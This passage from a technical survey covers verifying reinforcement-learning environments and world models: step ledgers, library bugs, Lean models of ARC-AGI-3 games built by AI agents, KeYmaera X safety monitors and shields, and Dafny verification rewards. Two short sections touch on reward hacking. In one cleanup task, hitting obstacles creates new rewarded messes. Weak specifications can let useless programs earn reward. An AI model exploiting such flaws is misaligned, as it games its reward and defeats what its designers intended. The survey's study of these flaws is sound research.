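The check that worked in the experiment, which Gou and Lu call a step ledger, requires no knowledge of the environment. One wrapper around the environment records the action that arrives at each step and everything the environment returns. A second wrapper, on the trainer's side, records what the trainer sends and receives. After the run, a program compares the two records step by step.

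They kept ledgers on three of the tasks. In the 585 runs with a boundary fault, the comparison caught every fault and identified the first wrong step and the field in which it occurred. Detection was guaranteed, as they acknowledge, because they define a boundary fault as a difference between the two sides. The results on false alarms and overhead are more informative. The comparison found no differences in the 81 runs without a boundary fault. On Pendulum, keeping the ledger added a median of 3% to the training time and did not change the trained weights. With the environment on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation, the comparison found all 21 faults, each from a single changed value.

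The main practical drawback is storage. A run on Hopper produced 150 MB of records. The comparison also happened only at the end, so a fault in the first minute would have spoiled the whole run without anyone noticing until then. Gou and Lu suggest comparing a short digest of each step during training instead, but they haven't built this yet.

They also tried comparing the final weights, byte for byte, with those of a fault-free run. This caught every boundary fault except those in 12 runs on Hopper, where the changed value was the last observation before a fall. When an episode ends in a fall, the backup formula multiplies the value of the last state by zero, so the trainer never uses that observation. The ledger caught these faults too, and they would matter to a trainer that used the observation. Comparing weights also requires a second, fault-free run that repeats exactly, which wasn't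 possible across two machines because their physics engines gave results that differed in the last digit from the first step onward.

The location of a check mattered as much as what it compared. A log of rewards on the trainer's side caught none of the boundary faults because it contained only values that had already crossed the boundary. TorchLean's contract is also on the trainer's side. But the contract and the ledger can be used together, because the contract stops a NaN before it reaches the agent, whereas the ledger would have reported it only after training.

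### Faults in real libraries

These faults also occur outside experiments. Gou and Lu list several that raised no error in widely used software. They found some themselves and took others from bug reports.

| Software | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| RLlib | An agent with no last observation got a reward of 0 instead of the environment's reward |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | Rewards that an agent earned while its opponent moved were lost |
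| PettingZoo 1.22 | One-dimensional continuous actions became whole numbers |
| SuperSuit | Information from the reset overwrote an episode's last observation |
| A StarCraft wrapper for MAPPO | The trainer learned from filler steps of dead agents as if they were real |
| Gymnasium 1.3 | The log left out the first reward of most episodes |
| RLlib 2.53 | The log showed one agent's return instead of the sum over several agents |

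The first five come from multi-agent libraries, each of which needs its own conventions for agents that move in turn or leave early. In PettingZoo, an action of 0.7 could silently become 0, a kind of conversion that TorchLean's parser does not allow.

Gymnasium's fault occurred when a program ran several copies of an environment together and reset each copy in the same step that ended its episode. Gou and Lu tested this with an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then stops, so every episode has a return of 15 and a length of 5. They ran three episodes in each of two copies. The log was right for the first episode in each copy, but for the other four it showed a return of 14 and a length of 4. In CartPole, which gives a reward of 1 per step, the fault would make a 200-step episode appear as 199 steps, and hardly anyone would notice. Version 1.4 fixes the fault.

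The agent received the correct rewards, and only the reported numbers were wrong. A step ledger can't detect this, because nothing changed on the way to the trainer. Gou and Lu therefore recommend keeping a second, simpler record beside the environment, with the number of episodes and each one's length and return, and comparing it with the trainer's log. This comparison caught every fault of this kind that they introduced. No theorem about an environment's transitions or rewards could have caught these faults, because the log isn't part of the environment.

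### When both records agree on a wrong value

A step ledger compares two copies of the same message, so it can't reveal that the environment computed the wrong value. With the charging benchmark's shrunken detour term, for example, both sides would have recorded the same tiny number. A runtime contract would have missed the error too, because the number was finite and well within any sensible range.

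Gou and Lu list this among the limitations of their method. A related problem arises when the trainer can reach a robot only through the manufacturer's software. The wrapper has to enclose that software, so it can't detect faults between the software and the motors.

Finding such errors requires an independent source for the correct values, such as a formal definition. If the environment is deterministic, the author can run the recorded actions through the Lean definition from the same initial state and compare the resulting observations and rewards with those in the ledger. In the charging benchmark, the results from a definition with the intended detour term would have differed from those in the ledger on the first trip with a detour.

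When the environment is random, the comparison has to be statistical. The Lean definition of the repairable machine gives a working machine a 40% chance of breaking when it runs, while the faulty Python version gives it 60%. In a ledger with 1,000 such steps, we would expect about 400 breakdowns under the Lean definition but find about 600. The standard deviation is about 15, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

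Comparing a Python simulator's recorded runs with the formal definition checks only what happened in those runs. If the Python version of a gridworld wraps around at the top edge but the definition does not, the record and the definition still agree at every step as long as no agent pushed against that edge.

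## Lean models of ARC-AGI-3 games written by AI agents

AI agents can now write a formal definition of a game to compare with its recorded steps, even when nobody has told them the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players aren't told the rules or goals and have to discover both by trying things. An agent scores well if it finishes the levels in few actions compared with a human baseline.

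In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a procedure for writing a Lean model of a game based on their play and proving theorems about it. The agent never sees the code of the engine, the program that runs the game, so the Lean model is only a hypothesis about how the engine behaves. The main concern is therefore the modelling gap, meaning any difference between the Lean model and the engine.

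### From play to a Lean model

The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent plays and writes each hypothesis about the game as a small Python program. Given a recorded transition (the screen before an action, the action, and the screen after it), the program returns true, false or "not applicable".
2. After each batch of actions, every hypothesis runs on every transition recorded so far. If one returns false or crashes, the agent has to revise or withdraw it before it can act in the game again.
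3. The agent defines the types of object in the game, rewrites the hypotheses as rules about these objects, and merges rules that describe the same mechanism.
4. It translates the objects and rules into Lean. Lean replays the winning run of each level and checks that the model goes through the same states and ends at the goal.
5. It proves theorems about the model, without `sorry`.

A rule vague enough to accept any transition would fit all recorded play, so step 3 needs a safeguard. Pan and colleagues create up to 120 corrupted transitions per game, for example by pairing the screen before one action with the screen after another. The merged rules must reject every corrupted transition that the old rules rejected.

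The merging follows ideas from category theory, and Lean checks a small statement about each merge. These statements are about the model's form, and the recorded play is the only evidence that its rules match the game.

### A belt of colored tiles

Pan and colleagues' running example is a game called lp85. On its first level, 20 colored tiles form a closed belt with two arrow buttons. One arrow moves every tile one place clockwise, and the other moves them one place counterclockwise. The player wins when a yellow tile reaches a marked slot.

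The state is the list of the tiles' colors, and an action is a click somewhere on the screen. Slightly simplified, the transition function looks like this:

```lean
def press (b : Button) (s : Colors) : Colors :=
  b.perm.map (fun i => s.getD i 0)

def move (board : Board) (s : Colors) : Act → Colors
  | .click x y =>
    match board.buttonAt x y with
    | none   => s
    | some b => press b s
```

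The list `perm` gives, for each place on the belt, the place its next tile comes from. A button with the list [3, 0, 1, 2] changes a belt of red, yellow, blue and red tiles to red, red, yellow and blue.

Later levels have other kinds of button, and the agent at first wrote eleven hypotheses about them. It then noticed that every button only rearranges tiles, and replaced all eleven with one rule, `press`. This rule rejected all 55 corrupted transitions that the eleven hypotheses had rejected, plus 21 more.

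The main theorem is that no list of clicks changes the number of tiles of any color. The proof is by induction on the list of clicks. A click that misses every button changes nothing, and a click on a button moves each tile to exactly one new place if the button's list contains every place exactly once. If the list above were [3, 0, 1, 1] by mistake, the result would be red, red, yellow and yellow, and the proof would fail.

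Pan and colleagues then recolored the level's only yellow tile. The theorem implies that the belt will never contain a yellow tile again, so no sequence of clicks, however long, wins in the model. Lean confirmed that a particular sequence of five clicks wins the original level.

The Lean model omits the click limit because the two rules about the bar that displays it stayed in Python. The impossibility proof still holds, since a limit can only rule out more sequences.

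### Results on the public games

Using Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, the procedure produced models of all 25 public games. Lean replayed the winning run of every level.

| | Total for 25 games |
|---|---|
| Levels won and replayed in Lean | 183 of 183 |
| Hypotheses written during play | 742 |
| Hypotheses withdrawn | 143 |
| Rules after merging | 283 |
| Rules translated into Lean | 220 |
| Theorems | 1,374 |
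| Actions in the scored runs | 7,448 |
| All actions, including exploration | 24,604 |
| Actions in the human baseline | 17,135 |

The replay compares only the parts of each game that the Lean model represents, and 63 of the 283 rules were never written in Lean. The scored runs used 43% as many actions as the human baseline, but in 22 games the agent had already practiced in earlier sessions. With exploration included, it used about 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline. Pan and colleagues report how many actions the experiment took but not how much money it cost.

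The agent scored 99.9 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the same language model when it couldn't run code. Lean probably contributed little to this score, because other agents that write code but no Lean proofs score between 99 and 100. Rodionov (2026) found in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that agents using GPT-5.5 did better when they described the games in plain text than when they had to write executable models with a flexible interface. Rodionov also cautions that such results show only that the public games have become too easy, since the agents were not tested on unseen ones.

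Checking the rules on screens that the agent never saw is a better test of the models. Pan and colleagues froze the rules and collected new transitions by pressing buttons at random. The lp85 rules accepted all 6,233 of them. In another game, ls20, the hypotheses written during play rejected about a third of the valid transitions. One reason was that bumping into a wall uses energy on every level, but the agent had done so on only two levels and had limited its hypothesis to those.

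Merging the rules corrected this, and the final ls20 rules rejected only 12 of 4,091 valid transitions. Those 12 rejections still contradict the real game, even though Lean had replayed every winning run of ls20 without a mismatch.

### Levels that cannot be won

Proving that a level can't be won takes a deeper understanding of the game than replaying a win, because the proof has to cover sequences that nobody has tried. Pan and colleagues tested this on sc25, a game in which a block moves through a maze and casts spells by clicking patterns on a panel. Each move or click uses one unit, completing a spell uses one more, and collecting fuel restores ten. They rearranged two levels, found the wins that used the fewest units by exhaustive search of the engine (19 and 36 units), and set each budget one unit lower.

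One way to prove such a level impossible is to give every state w a number V(w) that never exceeds the cost still needed to win. Lean has to check two conditions:

- V(w) ≤ cost of the step + V(w′) for every permitted step from w to w′
- V(w) ≤ 0 in every winning state

Adding up the first condition along a winning route shows that the route's total cost is at least the value of V at the starting state, much as in the bound on the repairable machine's return. In the gridworld, where each move has a cost of 1, V can be the distance to the goal.

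All six runs of the procedure, now with Claude Opus 5.5, produced a valid Lean proof that the level was impossible under the agent's rules. In twelve runs without the procedure, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced no such proof, but their instructions did not ask for one. The minimum costs that the agents reported are a fairer comparison. Four of the six runs with the procedure got the minimum right, compared with one of the twelve without it.

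The other two runs proved minimums that were too high, 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36. The first error came from a rule that the agent didn't know and had evidently never triggered in play. When the large block walks, the engine checks for fuel only under the block's top-left quarter. When a small block grows, the engine checks under the whole enlarged block, so growing can pick up fuel that walking misses.

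The last click of the growing spell normally costs 2 units, but if the block grows onto fuel, a refund brings the cost to −8. The agent's rules omitted this refund, so Lean checked V(w) ≤ 2 + V(w′) for this step, when the real game required V(w) ≤ −8 + V(w′). The proof was valid for the agent's rules, and its conclusion that 18 units were too few happened to be true of the real game too. With a budget of 19, the same proof would have wrongly ruled out a winnable level.

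Pan and colleagues then told both agents that a win in fewer actions existed, but not what it was. Within four more attempts, both had found the faulty rule and proved a correct bound. In the second case, the agent had attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain had blocked it. The recovery is impressive, but only someone who already knew of the better win could have given the hint.

### When an impossibility proof carries over

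A proof that a level cannot be won can hold for the real game even if the model is wrong in places, as long as the model reproduces every shortest winning route step by step. If the level could be won, it would have a shortest winning route, and that route would also win in the model, which contradicts the proof. Extra moves in the model don't affect this argument, but a missing move can make the conclusion false. Extra moves can invalidate a proof that a level can be won, but anyone can check that result by playing the winning sequence in the real game.

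Pan and colleagues tested which of the six proofs applied to the engine by generating every transition it allows within the budget and checking each proof's conditions on those transitions. They used the two corrected proofs in place of the faulty ones. Five of the six passed, but Pan and colleagues first had to extend three of those five to cover cases that the agent's model left out.

The sixth proof failed, although its minimum of 19 was correct, because the agent's rules let the block collect fuel where the game doesn't and left out a refund elsewhere. So a correct answer with a valid proof doesn't show that the rules are right.

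Pan and colleagues also planted errors. Their checks caught all 12 invalid proofs and all three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions, but none of the 18 wrong rules. A separate audit flagged all six vacuous theorems.

The proofs do help an agent find a model's wrong rules by testing it against the game. In another experiment on the first of the two levels, Claude Opus 5.5 received a model with one wrong rule and had to find a move where the game behaved differently from the model. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, in 29 when given a list of the rules that the impossibility proof depended on, and in 30 when told which rule was wrong.

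### "Verified" without a proof

Some researchers call a model of this kind verified even if nobody has proved anything about it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have language models write simulators in Python and then use the simulators to produce training examples. They accept a program if it has the right form and runs on test states without breaking the invariants its author declared. A second language model can also review it. They acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't prove that the program matches the true rules.

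The paper's introduction argues that once an accepted program reproduces the declared rules exactly, any remaining error lies in the specification or in perception, meaning the step from raw observations to a symbolic state. This is true only because a program that reproduces the rules exactly has no errors of its own. The paper's measurements show that a program can be accepted without reproducing the rules exactly. The table shows how four language models performed when given the correct rules in words.

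| Language model | Programs accepted | Accuracy of accepted programs on test transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15 of 15 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 15 of 15 | 87% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9 of 9 | 85% |

The programs also got worse as the worlds became more complicated. With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was 100% for four interacting rules, 53% for eight and 15% for sixteen. Stronger models than these small ones would presumably do better, but the errors were in the programs, not the specification.

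Such an error can go unnoticed in one of their test worlds, which simulates a software team. Each time the team ships a feature, its technical debt rises by 1 and the number of bugs rises by a quarter of the debt, rounded down. A program that mistakenly used a fifth would give the right answer until the debt reached 4. It would never make a count negative, so an invariant that forbids negative counts wouldn't catch the error.

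When Qwen 2.5 7B had to work out this world's rules from recorded random play alone, its programs got only 43% of the test transitions right. A 30-billion-parameter model got 33%. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the low scores to the data, because random play seldom builds up enough debt to show how bugs depend on it. In a follow-up with 108 candidate rules, random play failed to identify two of five hidden rules. A program that chose actions to distinguish between the remaining candidates identified all five, in 11.2 steps on average.

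Wrong rules also harm other models that learn from them. In a family of simulated diagnosis tasks, a language model reached 35% accuracy on new tasks when trained on correct labels, but only 19% when every training label was wrong.

### A model that predicts well and still loses

A model can be correct in almost all cases and still be a poor guide to play. Aguilar Martín (2026) demonstrated this in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* with a small chess-like game on a 5-by-5 board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general, but if both generals survive 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of games between players that move at random. Between competent planning programs, about a quarter to almost half of games reach the 100-move limit, depending on the measurement.

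Aguilar Martín compared two planners that choose moves by searching ahead in a model of the game. One planner's model was correct, and the other's lacked the piece-counting rule. The incomplete model was right about more than 98% of the states that its planner visited. But against an opponent with the correct model, that planner scored 40.4% and the other scored 49.5%, counting draws as half a win.

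Language models made the same mistake when the rules they received left out piece counting. Aguilar Martín accepted a program only if it predicted every transition in a sample of about 40 random games. Nine of 20 programs passed, all from samples in which piece counting had never decided a game. Planners using these nine programs scored 34.5%.

If a rule comes into play in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N independent games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is 36%. Bringing the chance below 5% would take 117 games.

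If a rule never comes into play in the sample, two models that differ only in whether they include it make identical predictions for every recorded transition. No score based on those predictions can favor the correct model, however good the learner is.

Aguilar Martín also proved that the wrong model can lower the planner's expected score by at most the probability that, at least once in a game, the search uses the model in a situation where it is wrong. Until that happens, a planner with the right model and the same random numbers would make the same moves. The search includes imagined positions, so a situation that never arises on the board can still mislead the planner.

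The GPT-5.4 models failed to write the missing rule even when given 54 recorded examples of it, but the smaller of the two wrote it correctly on the first try when it was stated in words. Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate rules but don't infer them. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for newer agents that can choose their own experiments, since their agents worked out most of the rules of 25 games.

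Testing on competent play takes little extra effort and can catch faults that random play misses. In Beacon, a hidden-information game that Aguilar Martín constructed, a faulty function for inferring the hidden state passed 8,156 checks from random play, but the planner that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a competent planner's game was enough to reveal the fault.

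### What the proof covers and what play covers

The first level of lp85 shows how claims that sound alike can rest on different evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| In the model, no click changes the number of tiles of any color | Lean proof |
| In the model, a certain five clicks win | Lean proof |
| In the game, the same five clicks win | The agent made them and won |
| In the game, buttons only rearrange tiles | 199 transitions from the agent's play and 6,233 from random play |
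| In the game, nobody can win the recolored level | Lean proof, if the agent has the buttons and the goal right |

The fourth claim is very plausible, but it generalizes from finitely many cases. All 6,432 transitions would look the same even if some button repainted a tile after a sequence of clicks that nobody had tried.

Checking every case is the only way to avoid this kind of generalization, and it is feasible for small games. Aguilar Martín compared a tic-tac-toe program written by a language model with a trusted version on all 5,478 reachable positions and all 16,167 transitions. The two differed only in the moves they listed for 880 positions where the game was already over, and a planner doesn't use those moves.

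Pan and colleagues did not prove any of their 25 models equal to its game's engine, but they came close for one altered level of lp85. Swapping two tiles on level 6 had made it unwinnable without changing the number of tiles of any color, so the color theorem could not prove this and the agent needed a different proof. Pan and colleagues exported all 7,500 configurations that the engine can reach on this level, with the effects of all seven buttons, and Lean checked each of the 52,500 transitions against the assumptions of that proof. Lean did not verify the exporting program, so if that program had recorded a transition wrongly, Lean would have checked the wrong transition.

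## Car and robot models with proofs and runtime monitoring

The altered level of lp85 had few enough configurations for Lean to check every transition. Nobody can do this for a car, because its position and speed are real numbers. Researchers instead describe the motion with differential equations and prove that a controller keeps the car safe as long as the equations hold. Since the equations may not fit the real car, some researchers add a runtime monitor, a program that compares the observed motion with the equations as the car drives.

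### Controller and physics in one program

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments while the physical world changes continuously. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for this logic. Users write the controller and the physics together as one program. For a car driving towards an obstacle, with positive constants A, B and e, the program and its safety claim look like this:

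```
v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2B)  →
[ { { a := −B
      ∪  ?( d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A e²/2 + e v) ); a := A } ;
    t := 0 ;
    { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ e }
  }* ] d ≥ 0
```

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the acceleration. The sign `∪` means that the controller may either brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, but it may accelerate only if the test after `?` holds. The line with the primes describes how the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, for any length of time up to the reaction time e. The star repeats the loop any number of times, and the square brackets mean that d ≥ 0 must hold after every possible run.

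Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a program of this form for a train in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, and *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) has a similar one for a car. The car program specifies only when the car may accelerate, so one proof covers every controller that obeys that condition, including a neural network that changes during training.

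### Braking before an obstacle

The test comes from the worst case, in which the car accelerates for the full reaction time before it can brake. It then covers e v + A e²/2, reaches a speed of v + A e, and needs another (v + A e)²/(2B) to stop. These add up to

v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A e²/2 + e v)

For v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, this is 10 + 1.4 × 1.01 = 11.41 m.

The proof uses the invariant d ≥ v²/(2B), which means that the car can still stop in time. While the car brakes, d falls at rate v, and so does the stopping distance v²/(2B), because its derivative is v × (−B)/B = −v. The difference between the two therefore stays constant. While the car accelerates, the difference shrinks, but the test guarantees that it is still not negative after e seconds. The invariant therefore holds after every pass through the loop, and it implies d ≥ 0.

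This argument works for all positive values of A, B and e, and for trips of any length. According to *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch, 2024), automated tools that compute all reachable states of a network and its surroundings can in practice cover at most a few seconds.

Now suppose the brakes are worn and slow the car at only 4 m/s². After accelerating for 0.1 s, the car is moving at 10.2 m/s and needs 10.2²/8 = 13.0 m to stop, so it needed to be about 14.0 m from the obstacle when it started accelerating. If it was 11.42 m away, as the test allows, it hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s. The theorem is still true because it is about a car that brakes at 5 m/s².

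### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined such proofs with reinforcement learning in a method they call justified speculative control. It uses two monitors, which a tool called ModelPlex derives from the verified program. The controller monitor checks whether an action is one that the proof permits. The model monitor checks whether the last observed transition fits the differential equations. At each step:

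1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the action taken and the current state with the equations.
2. If they fit, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If they don't fit, the learner may choose any action.
4. The car carries out the action, and the learner updates its policy.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the learner never reaches an unsafe state, even during training, if the equations describe the environment accurately. Once the model is known to be wrong, the learner is allowed to take actions the model forbids, because the proof no longer covers the "safe" actions. In some situations, a forbidden action may be the only one that helps.

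The model monitor is much stricter than a runtime contract that only checks ranges, because it computes what the speed should be, but it can do this only after the fact. The table tracks the car with worn brakes, which accelerates at time 0 and brakes from 0.1 s.

| Time | Distance left | Observed speed | Speed by the model | Distance the real brakes need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 11.42 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 12.5 m |
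| 0.1 s | 10.41 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.2 m/s | 13.0 m |
| 0.2 s | 9.41 m | 9.8 m/s | 9.7 m/s | 12.0 m |

The monitor detects the mismatch at 0.2 s, but the crash was already unavoidable at the start. It could not have detected the mismatch earlier, because worn brakes make no difference until the car uses them. If the car had tapped the brakes 60 m from the obstacle, the same monitor would have given the warning in plenty of time. Even then, someone would have to specify what the car should do next, because the method only lifts the restrictions.

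Measurement error causes another difficulty. In Fulton and Platzer's simplest example, the observed speed must match the equation exactly, which no real speedometer will achieve. If an engineer allows a difference of 0.2 m/s per step, the monitor never reports the worn brakes, because each check starts from the last observed speed and the difference is only 0.1 m/s each time.

### The cruise control experiments

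Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. They trained it with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for each state and action. They then ran each trained policy from every starting situation in which a crash was avoidable. In a second experiment, the simulator departed from the model by moving the cars 2 units closer together with 5% probability. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

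| Training | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored, simulator fits the model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary, simulator fits the model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Monitored, with disturbances | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary, with disturbances | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored learner almost never crashed, but it fell behind the car in front in 96% of cases. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the ordinary learner, but their table contradicts this. Steady following was more common than with the ordinary learner, but still occurred in fewer than 4% of cases. The proof doesn't rule out falling behind, because a car that always increases its distance never crashes.

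They also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model. When disturbances had a 50% probability, this reduced the number of starting situations that ended in a crash from 41 to 34.

The disturbances in these experiments were brief, so the model usually matched the environment again at the next step. Worn brakes would be harder to handle, because every braking step would fail the check and leave the learner free to accelerate towards the obstacle at the next step.

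### Safe exploration from images

Fulton and Platzer's learner received the exact positions of the cars from the simulator. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on images instead. They first trained a neural network to locate the objects that matter for safety, using artificial scenes made from one picture of each object and one background. During the agent's training, a monitor checks each action against the detected positions and replaces any unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. The agent still receives the whole image, so it can learn about rewards that the safety model leaves out.

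The proof allows for detection errors. In the braking example, if the measured distance can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, the car may accelerate only when that measurement is at least 11.91 m, rather than 11.41 m.

Hunt and colleagues illustrate this with a short formula that contains a sign error. They measure the distance as x − o, where x is the car's position and o the obstacle's, but in their equations x can only increase. The car therefore starts beyond the obstacle and drives away from it. The theorem is true even for a controller that always accelerates, so it places no requirement on braking. The distance should be o − x. The error doesn't affect the experiments, since three of the four tasks used models verified in earlier work and the fourth was a simple discrete game.

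The table compares their method with ordinary PPO. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Task | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, monitored | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs and avoid Os | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

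The last task has a deliberate flaw in its rewards. When the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle is replaced by new messes, which the agent is rewarded for cleaning up. The monitor blocks this trick because it doesn't use the rewards. But neither agent learned the task well, so the result shows mainly that the monitor works.

The safety theorem assumes that the detector is never wrong by more than the stated margin, that the equations are correct, and that a safe action is always available. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild, which seems right for simple drawings with a few colored shapes but much less so for a camera in fog. Unlike Fulton and Platzer, they use no model monitor, so their system wouldn't detect worn brakes even after the car had braked.

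### A simulator that contradicts its specification

The best evidence on how well such models fit comes from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They worked on a published case study of a highway car controlled by a neural network. The case study came with a written specification and a simulator called highway-env. They proved in KeYmaera X that a car on a single lane never hits the car in front, however long the trip, if its actions pass a test. The test contains the same reaction-time term as the braking example. It also assumes the worst case, in which the car in front may brake at full strength at any moment and the car behind can rely only on weaker brakes.

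The simulator didn't match the specification, in which "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting with direct control of acceleration and trained a new network.

A search for every situation in which this network breaks the proved rule found 14,917 regions of such situations. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes when the front car drove normally and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop. One reason is that front cars rarely brake hard in the simulator, so the network had hardly any chance to learn from such braking.

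In 1,000 runs with a braking front car and weak brakes, the network alone crashed 996 times. It never crashed when a monitor replaced its unsafe actions with braking, or when a shield made it take its highest-ranked safe action. Each method raised its average reward from 5.44 to 16.47.

Prebet and colleagues had to weaken the model monitor because the simulator differed from the equations so often that the full monitor would have switched the shield off in most situations. They replaced it with a check that the car can still stop safely from its current state. They also had to widen the limits of this check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The weaker check keeps the shield on but no longer tests whether the car moves as the equations predict, so a car with worn brakes could pass it until shortly before a crash.

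A second network, trained with front cars that often made emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The systematic search still found 11,059 regions where the network broke the rule, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes. In 221 cases, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, although the proof rules out such crashes.

The cause was the simulator's arithmetic. It moves the cars in small time steps, and the error depends on the step size. Suppose a simulator moves a car at its old speed for a whole step of 0.1 s before reducing the speed. A car braking from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² then takes 10.5 m to stop instead of 10 m, and hits an obstacle at 10.2 m. With steps of 0.01 s, it stops after 10.05 m, before reaching the obstacle.

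In this case the error was in the simulator rather than the equations. Prebet and colleagues generally treated their model as correct because the written specification supported it, but they point out that in other projects the error may be in the model, and there may be no written specification to check.

### Safety margins and cautious bounds

Mitsch outlines, without experiments, a monitor that reports a safety margin instead of only a yes or no. The margin measures how far an action is from being unsafe. For the car at 10 m/s, accelerating has a margin of 3.59 m when the obstacle is 15 m away and −0.41 m when it is 11 m away. Adding the margin to the reward would let an agent learn about danger without crashing. But this isn't generally potential-based shaping, so it could change which policy is best. For example, if the margin is weighted too heavily, the car earns the most reward by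 staying far from everything.

Mitsch also suggests comparing the margins seen in training with those on the real machine. This could reveal the worn brakes that a tolerant monitor misses. With good brakes, d − v²/(2B) stays constant while the car brakes, but with the worn ones it shrinks by 1.6 m during the first second of braking from 10 m/s. The difference is too small to notice in a single step but becomes obvious as it adds up, although it appears only once the car brakes.

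An ordinary model monitor starts from an optimistic assumption and may detect too late that it was wrong. Feng and colleagues avoid this late warning by starting from a pessimistic model. Their shield first assumes the weakest brakes the model's author considers possible, then permits more as measurements show that the brakes are better.

Suppose the manufacturer guarantees only 3 m/s² of braking. A car travelling at 10 m/s may then accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 18.4 m away. The brakes actually achieve 4 m/s², and each measurement of this value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the shield is allowed a one-in-a-million risk of being wrong, a single measurement of 4 m/s² gives a lower bound of only 1.6 m/s², which is weaker than the manufacturer's guarantee. An average of 4 m/s² over 100 independent measurements raises the bound to 3.76 m/s² and reduces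 the required distance to 14.8 m, still more than the 14.0 m the car needs with its actual braking.

Each such estimate uses up part of a fixed budget for total risk. The agent can learn when to make an estimate, but it has to choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values. Otherwise it could pick the most favorable ones and cause the shield to overestimate how good the brakes are.

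Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations of trains, a robot and an aircraft. No shielded agent crashed. In the aircraft task, the agent without a shield crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in testing. Its average return was 6.7, compared with 6.6 with the adaptive shield and 4.5 with a fixed shield, which didn't learn. The difference between the two shields was larger for a robot that had to find a bridge over a river in the dark. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk along the bank with its lamp on until it saw the bridge, and its return was 4.2. With the fixed shield, its return was −5.0 because the shield never learned where crossing was safe.

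The guarantee still depends on the form of the model. In one of the train examples, the real acceleration is a fixed multiple of the commanded one plus a constant, and the shield's bounds on the multiple and the constant can only get tighter. If the brakes weaken as they heat up on a long descent, the shield keeps using bounds based on measurements from when they were cold. The framework can handle changing quantities, such as track slope, but only if the model's author includes the change in the model and states how fast it can happen.

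## Programming tasks whose reward is a formal verification result

In some programming tasks, a language model writes a program and earns reward if a verifier proves that the program meets its specification. In the car and robot studies, by contrast, proofs limited what an agent could do, but its reward came from an ordinary simulator.

Using a formal verification result as the reward nearly removes the modelling gap, because the verifier checks the submitted program itself, not a simplified model of a machine. But the specification gap becomes more important, because training favors any program that satisfies the specification, and a useless program can satisfy a weak one.

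### Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. Preconditions, marked `requires`, state what must hold when a method (a named piece of code) starts, and postconditions, marked `ensures`, state what must hold when it finishes. This method computes a customer's change:

```dafny
method Change(price: int, paid: int) returns (change: int)
  requires 0 <= price <= paid
  ensures change >= 0
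  ensures price + change == paid
{ change := paid - price; }
```

Dafny proves both postconditions for every price and payment that the precondition allows. Without the `requires` line, the proof would fail, because a customer who paid 5 for an item costing 8 would get −3 in change. Dafny would still accept the method without the last postcondition, but it would also accept `change := 0`, which is wrong unless the customer pays the exact price.

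Dafny translates a program and its specification into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver, so its users don't normally write proofs step by step as they would in an interactive proof assistant like Lean. They rely on the translation and the solver being correct instead of on a small kernel. The programmer usually has to supply invariants for loops. For a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, the invariant might be that the sum after i rounds is i(i + 1)/2. Dafny may reject a correct program if its invariants are too weak, so a model has to learn to write invariants as well as code.

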